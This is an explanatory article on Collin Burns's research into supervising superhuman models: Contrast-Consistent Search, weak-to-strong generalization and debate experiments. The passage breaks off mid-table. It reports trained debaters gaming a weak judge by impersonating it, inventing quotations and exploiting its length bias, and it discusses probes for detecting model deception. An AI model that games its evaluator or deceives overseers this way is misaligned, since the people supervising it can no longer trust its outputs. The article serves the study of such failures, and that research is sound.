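# Collin Burns's case for studying the supervision of superhuman models by experiment

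## Burns's argument for experiments on a future problem (2022 to 2023)

Superalignment is the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, has argued since 2022 that people can study this problem by experiment before such systems exist. He first made the case as a doctoral student at Berkeley and continued to make it on OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed in July 2023. He later worked at Anthropic. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then dropped him. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else during his onboarding. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* repeated a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign.

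The standard way to make a language model behave as people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters compare a model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method depends on the raters being able to tell whether an output is good.

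In a December 2023 talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns used computer code to show where training on human ratings fails. Today a coding assistant might return a few lines that double a number. A rater can read them and see whether the model misunderstood the request, which is what matters for alignment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the paper that the talk previewed, describes a hypothetical superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater can tell whether the program does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. Asking the model does not help, because the rater cannot check its answers either. The rater can still state a preference, but a reward model trained on it will learn what looks good to someone who does not understand the code.

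Burns saw two ways that training a superhuman model on human ratings could go wrong. The training might confine the model to claims that raters can assess, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a superhuman model. Or the model might learn to make false claims that raters accept. In late 2022 he gave an example of the problem that did not involve code. Suppose someone trains a model to predict news articles from their publication dates, and it becomes good at predicting articles that nobody has written yet. The model would then contain a great deal of knowledge about the world that people lack, and nobody had a method, even in principle, for extracting it.

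Burns made no firm forecast of when superhuman models would arrive, but he had a reason not to wait. He had helped write MMLU, a broad exam for language models designed to be very hard, and by his account models had solved it within three years.

### Theory, experiment and the analogous setup

Researchers can't experiment directly on superhuman models because the models do not exist yet, and if one did, scoring it would take someone who already knew the right answers. Burns thought that alignment researchers had mostly responded in one of two unsatisfactory ways. Some worked on theory. They addressed the future problem itself, but without the experimental feedback that has driven machine learning for the past decade, and he worried that much of their work was either ungrounded or intractable. Others ran experiments on current models, which gave them feedback only about situations in which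 humans could still judge the output. If a method based on human ratings makes GPT-3 truthful, that is little evidence that it would work on a model whose statements no rater can check, because the method depends on accurate ratings.

Burns's solution was to ask what separates today's models from the ones he worried about, and to remove the most important difference from the experiment. In the *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* talk, he called a setup analogous if its results today are qualitatively similar to the results researchers would find in the future. Roughly, this means the ranking of methods and the ways they fail must carry over to a superhuman system, but the accuracy figures can differ.

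The difference Burns ranked first is that humans can supervise present models but will not be able to supervise later ones. He has tried two ways to remove this difference.

One approach is to use no human labels. A method that never relies on human judgment has no obvious reason to work on questions that humans can answer but fail on questions that they cannot. Testing it on answerable questions, where researchers can check the results, may therefore show how well it would work on the ones they cannot answer. In 2022, Burns and three colleagues built such a method, Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a true-or-false signal in a model's internal activity. Burns also ruled out using the model's own text, because that text is largely a prediction of what a human would say and so reintroduces human error.

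The other route keeps the labels but takes them from a weak model. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a large model trained on its labels stands in for the superhuman system. Burns said it would be a huge milestone to align GPT-4 as well as it was already aligned, using supervision only from GPT-2 and none from humans. A model that can write complicated code presumably already has some grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted, so the weak model's labels only have to draw out that knowledge, not teach the strong model anything new. Burns and colleagues ran such experiments in 2023, and the strong models outperformed their weak supervisors but fell well short of what they could do with correct labels.

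In both kinds of experiment, the researchers score the model against an answer key that they withhold from it. A listener at the talk asked how anyone could tell, with only human labels and a superhuman model, whether the model had generalised as the humans intended. Burns granted that researchers would no longer be able to check test accuracy. He suspected that they could estimate the answer without labels, for instance by looking at whether several very different generalisations all fit the supervision, in which case nobody should trust the one that training happened to produce. This is a large gap, and he described closing it as mostly future work.

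Removing one difference from the future problem still leaves the others. Both routes have particular trouble with imitation of humans. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what its supervisors would say, including their mistakes, whereas today's large models have not had comparable training in predicting small ones. A current model may also represent only what a human would call true, which would leave a label-free method nothing further to find. Burns acknowledged these problems and wanted researchers to keep revising the setup as they learned more about future models.

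Burns's disagreement with the theoretical approach is clearest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of how to get a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. Paul Christiano and colleagues, who posed the problem, asked for a method that works even under worst-case assumptions. A method fails their test if someone can describe a network that training might produce and that would defeat it, however improbable that network is. Burns wanted much the same thing from a model but did not require a method to work in the worst case.

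His reason was that trained networks are repeatedly found to be better organised than any theory guarantees. Vision models learn to detect edges, and language models learn to represent sentiment. In word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". Burns expected truth to have extra structure because it obeys logic. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and few other things a network might represent have this property. Burns proposed to exploit such regularities, which worst-case research has to ignore because nothing guarantees them. He also assumed, for the time being, that the model was not actively trying to obscure its representations.

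Burns is betting that the convenient structure will persist in models above human level, and he could be wrong. If it fades, experiments on weaker models may give no warning, and failures of that sort are the reason people study the worst case. The bet lets researchers try an idea now and find out within days if it doesn't work.

### Debate and recursive reward modeling

Burns thought much of the alignment field was pursuing scalable oversight, another answer to the same problem. Scalable oversight methods help human supervisors judge work they could not judge on their own.

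The best-known scheme is debate. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) summarizes it, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, such as which of two outputs is better, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. The judge need not be able to answer the question alone. The scheme relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If one debater calls the million-line program safe, the other can point to the line that deletes the user's files, so the judge only has to read that line.

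Recursive reward modeling breaks the evaluation of a model's output into smaller tasks. People first use RLHF to train helper models on narrow tasks they can still assess, such as describing what one module of a program does or writing a test that would expose a bug. They then use those helpers to assess a harder task, train a better helper on it, and repeat. In iterated amplification, a closely related method, a person splits a question among copies of a model, and the next model learns to reproduce the combined answer.

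Scalable oversight methods all improve the supervision, whereas Burns wanted models that behave well where supervision does not reach. Scalable oversight needs tasks that break into parts or are easier to check than to do, while Burns's approach needs the trained model to have a suitable internal structure. Burns and colleagues called the two approaches complementary, but the border between them is blurry. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) classifies scalable oversight as a form of weak-to-strong generalization in which the weak party provides the rewards.

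Burns thought the rival programme, debate and amplification, had a "reasonable chance of working". His main objection was that too many people were working on too few agendas when the field had not yet settled what a good approach looks like, even at a high level. He also doubted that human oversight would add much to the search for what a model represents as true.

### Is debate still mostly theory?

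Burns and colleagues classified earlier work much as Burns had. They put debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling among the proposals that addressed the real problem but had stayed within "primarily theoretical frameworks and toy problems". That is a fair description of the founding papers of 2018. In the first debate experiments, for example, debaters revealed information about an image to a judge with limited abilities.

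It was already a little out of date for debate as a whole. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that 2022 experiments with human debaters on reading-comprehension questions did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, and that a 2023 study found a benefit with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. Results in 2024 were also mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but much less reliably when everyone saw the same material.

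In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why debate gives good results in some cases and null results in others. In their protocol, a strong model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends the solution unopposed. The tasks were programming problems and abstract grid puzzles with checkable answers. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. The score counts right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims rather than merely summarising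 them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are weak evidence for a general rule. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and one independent critique brought most of the benefit.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to win, which nobody had done with the earlier models. They trained it in two roles. "Alice" solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and "Bob" criticises the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour, and Bob's is the remainder.

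Without Bob, training went much as one would expect from Burns's argument: Alice's reward rose while the accuracy of the solutions fell. Alice learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob, and this trick appeared in about 90 percent of cases by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held close to its peak of 74.7 percent. The peak was 72.6 percent without debate and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the remaining gap. The gain of about two points is small, but the stability matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

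To get this result, the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early runs, Bob could write at any length and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. They think players in debate training will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

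The 2023 label therefore no longer fits debate, at least for mathematics and code, though none of this bears on recursive reward modeling. The newer experiments also follow the design Burns recommended, in which a weak model stands in for the human and the correct answers are used only for scoring. Kenton and colleagues defend their weak judge on those grounds. They also note a difference from the future case, which is that their judge and debaters have similar architectures and training data, while a human and a superhuman system would not. This supports Burns's view of method but weakens his reasons to look beyond debate, since debate can be studied with the same kind of experiment.

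*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) combined debate with weak-to-strong training. The researchers had two instances of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposing answers over three turns. They then trained four 7-billion-parameter models on correct labels, attaching a debate transcript to every question and using a different debate for each model. They averaged the four models' predictions to make weak labels, and trained the 14-billion-parameter model on those labels. Their main measure is the share of an accuracy gap that this student model recovers. The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels.

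| Task | Weak supervisor | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, debate-aided labels | Ceiling | Gap recovered, ordinary to debate-aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44.1% to 76.5% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51.3% to 69.2% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30.4% to 56.5% |
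| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35.0% to 70.0% |

The last column looks far more impressive than the others because the gaps are only two to four points wide, so an extra point of accuracy or less can raise the recovered share by 20 or 30 points. On the preference task, which is the closest to what a reward model does, every accuracy is around the 50 percent that guessing would give on a balanced two-way choice. Even training on correct labels barely improved the strong model there, so recovering 70 percent of that improvement is a very small gain.

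On SciQ, most of the improvement came from using several debates. The recovered share was 50.0 percent with a single weak model and one transcript, 52.9 percent with four models and the same transcript, and 76.5 percent with four models and four different debates. Lang and colleagues present their work as the first demonstration of a simple combination of the two approaches, but *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had already described a weak model that reads the arguments of two opposed models before it labels SciQ questions for a strong student. The 2025 study's strong model had only twice as many parameters as its weak ones. Lang and colleagues name this narrow gap as a limitation and suggest repeating the study with larger models.

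## Finding what a model holds true without human labels (2022 to 2023)

A debate needs a judge, and the judge is the part most likely to fail as models improve. Burns's first idea was to remove the judge. Christiano liked the argument that a method free of human judgment has no obvious reason to break once models pass human level. But he worried that human level may still be a special point for language models, whatever method researchers use to read them, because the models learn from text that people wrote.

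Burns thought the field had neglected unsupervised methods because they seemed impossible. He was hopeful because true sentences tend to appear with other true sentences, so a model that tracks whether a passage is true should be better at predicting what follows.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS requires a trained language model, which it leaves unchanged, and a set of yes-no questions without their answers.

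The researchers write out each question twice, once with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true, but nobody records which. They run both versions through the model and read its activations at the end of each one. The activations are a long list of numbers the model computes internally.

The two lists differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The difference due to wording could easily be large enough to hide the difference due to truth. To remove the wording difference, the researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts.

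They then fit a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. Writing $\tilde\phi(x)$ for the normalised activations of text $x$, the probe computes $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$. Here $\theta$ is a direction in the space of activations, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The hope is that $p(x)$ will be the probability that the text is true. Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

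$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

$x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ the "No" text. The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term, confidence, is small when at least one of them is near zero. With invented numbers for the cat question:

| $p$ for "Yes" | $p$ for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
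|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.9216 | 0.0004 | 0.922 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The confidence term penalises a probe that always gives 0.5, which is perfectly consistent but useless, and the consistency term penalises one that confidently calls everything false. To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. If $p(x^+)$ is 0.80 and $p(x^-)$ is 0.30, the average is 0.75, so the answer is yes.

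A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has the same loss as one that gives 0.05 and 0.95, though their answers are opposite. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it can't tell which group is "yes". In the experiments, Burns and his coauthors scored both labelings against the answer key and kept the better one. They also described, but did not test, a way to identify the groups without labels. If two statements come from different groups, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. Whichever group the joined statement falls into is the false one.

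### What the experiments found

The team tested six models on ten question-answering datasets, on subjects such as the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles and common sense. They compared their method with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it gives the higher probability. They adjusted the threshold so that the two answers came up equally often, which made this baseline about five points stronger. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

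CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for prompting and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. It was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The four-point gain over prompting varied by model. Accuracy rose from 58.8 to 71.5 percent on T5 but fell by two points on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain would be just under two points.

Some of the better evidence comes from cases where the model's outputs were unreliable. When Burns and colleagues put the label in the middle of an Amazon review prompt, CCS was 93.7 percent accurate, compared with 71.6 percent for the outputs of the model, DeBERTa. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews also transferred well to the other tasks, which is hard to explain if it had learned something peculiar to reviews.

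The team also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This clearly lowered the prompted accuracy of only one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. An opening with correct answers had much the same effect, which weakens the result, since the strange text may simply have disrupted the model. CCS was also less robust when the researchers read the activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the part that produces its output. Its accuracy there fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent.

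### Burns's plan for superhuman models

Burns was more cautious about the result than many of its admirers. He wrote that it did not show that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense, or that CCS could separate what a model believes from what a human would say. CCS also had not recovered any superhuman knowledge or been shown to catch a model that was actively lying, and he thought the field lacked good tests for either. It still sometimes performed at chance, but he was surprised that anyone could do better than chance with unlabelled activations at all.

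Burns had a plan for extending this work to a superhuman model. CCS might pick up the model's prediction of what a human would say instead of the model's own view. Burns expected the model to represent only a few "truth-like" features of this kind, since it would have little use for constantly tracking, say, whether Bill Gates would agree with a sentence. Researchers could use a search like CCS to find one such feature, then search for another that was uncorrelated with it, and repeat until they had them all. He imagined that they would then need one to three bits of information to identify the model's own view, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

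Burns proposed distinguishing what a model believes from what it thinks a human would say by using questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The feature for what a human would say should be near 50 percent on these questions, because a human would not know the answer. The feature for what the model believes should be far from 50 percent. A model might also represent what a misaligned AI would say, and that feature would be far from 50 percent too. Burns suggested that a simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from the honest ones.

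Christiano thought the choice between labels and no labels mattered little compared with how simply the model represents truth. If truth is a single direction, then answering honestly is a much simpler rule than almost any way of faking it, and a probe trained on labels with a preference for simple rules should find that rule too. He thought unsupervised methods were mainly useful as a check, since anyone who needs the labels to get good results should suspect overfitting. He was unconvinced by Burns's case that "report the truth" would be simpler to decode from a superhuman model than "give the answer that minimises the loss", though he thought this would more likely than not hold for some time past human level.

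He also found it unsurprising that CCS could match prompting, because a model probably represents the answer it is about to give quite cleanly. The evidence therefore had to come from how far CCS beat prompting. Christiano estimated that CCS closed about half the gap between prompting and the labelled probe. Based on the averages, it closed about a quarter of the gap, or 40 percent if the baseline is prompting without the adjusted threshold.

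Burns agreed that a check would be valuable. But he hoped to combine enough properties to identify the truth uniquely, which might work even where the representation was not simple. He expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment, and gave his hypothesis a probability of 75 to 80 percent. Most of that probability depended on people being able to easily prompt a superhuman model, or adjust its training, to represent truth this way if it did not do so by default. He guessed that Christiano might put the probability at 60 percent, not far below his own estimate.

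### Banana, shed and Alice

The plan depends on few features other than truth passing the CCS test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can pass it. One such property is whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text for even questions, and the reverse for odd questions. Each pair adds up to one and contains a zero, so the loss is zero, and the probe answers "yes" to exactly the even questions. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that it can be linear or that training will find it.

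The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, therefore ran experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". A probe that detected only "Banana" would break the consistency rule, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. According to the researchers, the probe instead found a combination, "banana with positive, or shed with negative", which the normalisation does not remove.

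In a more realistic version of the banana experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a subtler version, the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then matched Alice's answers on questions about companies and the correct answers on everything else.

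This evidence has limits. A model trained to follow instructions needed to see the opinion several times before the effect was as clear. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe in the first Alice test may have tracked only whether two words in the prompt matched. They tried to show that CCS could pick up the mistaken beliefs of political groups, and mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. But ordinary wording also affected the probes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, telling the model to take questions literally made the probes more accurate. A probe that detected the model's knowledge should have given the same answers with or without that instruction.

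They rejected Burns's expectation that the list would be short. Predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. A superhuman model could also simulate other superhuman agents, which seems the harder problem for Burns. His test on unanswerable questions would rule out the simulated humans but not a simulated superhuman, which would be just as confident as the model itself.

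The experiments also cast doubt on the explanation for why CCS worked. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which data vary most and does not use the logic of negation. Applied to the differences between paired activations, it scored 70.1 percent in the original paper, only a point behind CCS. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested each of the two terms in the CCS loss alone. On film reviews, full CCS scored 87 percent, the confidence term 81 percent, and the consistency term 60 percent. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions with high variance, much as PCA does.

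One researcher who later reviewed the work concluded that the results came from the paired texts rather than the loss function. The reviewer had expected CCS to fail and credited Burns for trying it when others were sceptical, but thought that some of the paper's claims were overstated and that the original form of CCS was not especially promising. The reviewer also objected to using the answer key to fix the missing bit, because this meant CCS could never score below chance, but thought the results broadly held up in a fairer comparison.

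### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

CCS has remained erratic. Using it with Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem got 99 percent accuracy on statements about cities and 54 percent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their version looks for a direction in which paired activations cancel out relative to their overall spread. It can be solved in one step, so it doesn't depend on random starting points, but its accuracy is about the same.

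*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. The team gave Llama models pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt had a character agree with one solution at random, scores for most methods, label-free or not, fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered scores by less than five points. On statements by politicians, nearly every method tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The team also tried the fix from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which normalises clusters of activations separately to suppress such distractions, but it did not change their conclusions.

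Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. Burns had wanted to use confidence to tell the model's view from a human's. The test is indirect, because these questions were not beyond human knowledge, but it suggests that confidence is a poor way to do this. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has an answer key.

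Burns's expectation that truth has a simple representation has held up better than CCS. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence, from models of up to 70 billion parameters, that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. But in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements got negated statements exactly backwards in a model's early layers, though not in its middle layers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes carried over between five kinds of truth but missed lies told to please the user. The transfer was better in base models than in chat models, so training a base model to chat seems to separate this kind of lying from other falsehood.

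These probes all use labels, and so does most current work on catching deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that one trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly in chat. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words, but it trains them on transcripts that someone had to label correctly. Burns had turned to unsupervised methods for cases where nobody knows the correct labels.

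## Letting a weak model supervise a strong one (2023 to 2024)

Burns's second approach uses labels even though many will be wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, he and eleven colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a capable model can learn from the labels of a much less capable one. They used models from the GPT-4 family that had only learned to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" model in these experiments is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

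The team split each dataset in half. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on the correct labels for one half and had it label the other half. They then trained a large model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. The score from this second training run is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of the best the model can do on the task.

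Burns hoped the weak model's labels would only have to draw out what the strong model already knew. But training also rewarded the strong model for copying the weak model's mistakes, so he was unsure what would happen.

The researchers measured the outcome as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

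If the supervisor is 60 percent accurate, the student 75 percent and the ceiling 90 percent, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1.

The team repeatedly checked students against the correct answers while developing their methods, which could have favored methods that happened to suit their test questions. To guard against this, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks during development.

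### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

The first group of tasks were 22 standard language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the team converted to yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors. Larger students tended to recover more, and the largest often recovered more than 50 percent. This trend is encouraging because superhuman models could be far more capable than the humans supervising them.

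The trend reversed in chess, where the models had to find the best move in puzzles from the website Lichess. PGR could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size, but it fell as the student grew and was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors left some students worse at the puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training.

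The third task was reward modeling, using human comparisons of ChatGPT replies. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 percent, even when the two models were fairly close in size. This task is the closest to RLHF, and Leike (2024), a co-author, said in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it was the one he really cared about. He took the result as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models smarter than their raters, but added that this was an argument by analogy and not a proof, because humans differ from small models.

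One reader of the paper questioned its analogy, arguing that it might be good if a superhuman model trained on people's preferences simply reproduced them. That would be a failure only where people cannot judge what they are rating, and the reader doubted that anyone would keep collecting ratings they knew to be nearly random when they could instead tell the model in general terms what they want. The objection has some force, because the experiment does not distinguish a supervisor with the right goals but too little understanding from one with different goals.

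### Three attempts to recover more

With unlimited data and training, a student would learn to reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student not fitting its labels too well. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR on the language tasks and 5 on reward modeling, but finding that point requires correct labels.

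Larger students agreed less often with the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers had expected the opposite, since larger models usually fit their training data better. In a February 2024 talk, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns's co-author Pavel Izmailov said the team did not fully understand this result.

The team's most successful remedy was the confidence loss, which makes it easier for the student to disagree with its supervisor:

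$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer is yes, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. Cross-entropy (CE) is a standard penalty for predictions that differ from a target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the supervisor's labels count most early in training, and rises to 0.75 for the largest students.

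Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. The student's answer rounds to 1, so at full weight its training target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, which still favors "yes" even though the supervisor's probability favors "no".

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The paper's introduction gives a higher starting point, about half the gap, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

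The method slightly hurt smaller students, made results worse on two or three of the 22 datasets, and did not help with reward modeling. It also used the fact that half the test answers were "yes". The team set the rounding cutoff so that half the student's answers would be "yes" too. This made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

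A listener at the February talk worried about using a loss that encourages a strong model to favour its own predictions over an aligned supervisor's labels. Burns replied that he expected the eventual supervisor to be a human, and that he saw the method as a way to communicate the desired behaviour, not to pass alignment from one model to another. His reply did not settle the worry, because the loss strengthens whatever the strong model already tends to predict, which helps only if those predictions are better than the labels.

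For chess, the team tried bootstrapping, an old idea in alignment research. They had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models in total, rather than having the small model supervise a very large one directly. PGR rose, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept improving where it had previously levelled off. In early tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. That makes sense, because small steps help only if students recover a larger share of narrow gaps than of wide ones, and this was true only of chess.

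For reward modeling, the team tried generative finetuning. Before showing the student any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, ignoring which reply the raters had preferred. They hoped to make the relevant concepts more salient, meaning more readily represented inside the model. The finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model given the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, which can't be identified without the correct labels, it brought PGR to between 30 and 40 percent. Some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, so the text may have given the student help that a superhuman model would not get.

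Most other ideas failed, including standard ways of keeping a model from fitting its labels too closely and training it to answer rephrased questions consistently. Training on just the supervisor's most confident labels helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60 percent accuracy. The team did not fully tune these methods. Human preferences remained difficult for later researchers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that two people had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23, though a group of AI agents then reached 0.97.

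Another experiment bears on Christiano's suggestion that truth might be a single direction in a model's activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels was 72 percent accurate, compared with 82 percent for training the whole model on correct labels, so the right answer was not fully available to a linear probe. But when the researchers first trained the model on weak labels and then fitted the probe with correct ones, the probe was 78 percent accurate. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations.

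A listener at Burns's December 2023 talk asked whether it would be better to ignore the weak labels and just prompt the strong model. Burns said prompting was competitive only for the very largest models. In the paper, prompting those models with five correctly labelled examples worked nearly as well as full training on many tasks. That makes the language results less impressive, because much of GPT-4's knowledge of these tasks was easy to draw out anyway. Training with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompts with weakly labelled examples.

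### Easy imitation and leaked answers

The researchers named two disanalogies that could make their results too optimistic, and ran a first test of each.

The first, which Burns raised in his talk, is that a superhuman model may imitate its supervisors' errors more easily than these students could. To see what happens when imitation is easy, the team added the weak model's label to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its supervisor by copying a word from the prompt.

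Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks. This is an extreme case, because the questions given to a superhuman model won't all include the rater's answer. But it shows that the main result can disappear even when the labels are just as accurate.

Further tests showed that the kind of error matters as well as the number. When the team flipped correct labels at random, students were much more accurate than their labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When the team flipped the labels of the longest questions instead, students quickly learned the pattern. In a simplified experiment on science questions, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's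 answers exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. A high PGR on one kind of error is therefore weak evidence about human errors, which are unlikely to be random.

The second disanalogy is that the models' training text probably contained human-level answers to similar questions. GPT-4 was very likely trained on simple science questions much like the ones in the tests. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may be things nobody has written down, and it could be harder to draw out.

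The team tested this with image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were linear probes on two DINO models, which had learned from unlabeled images.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
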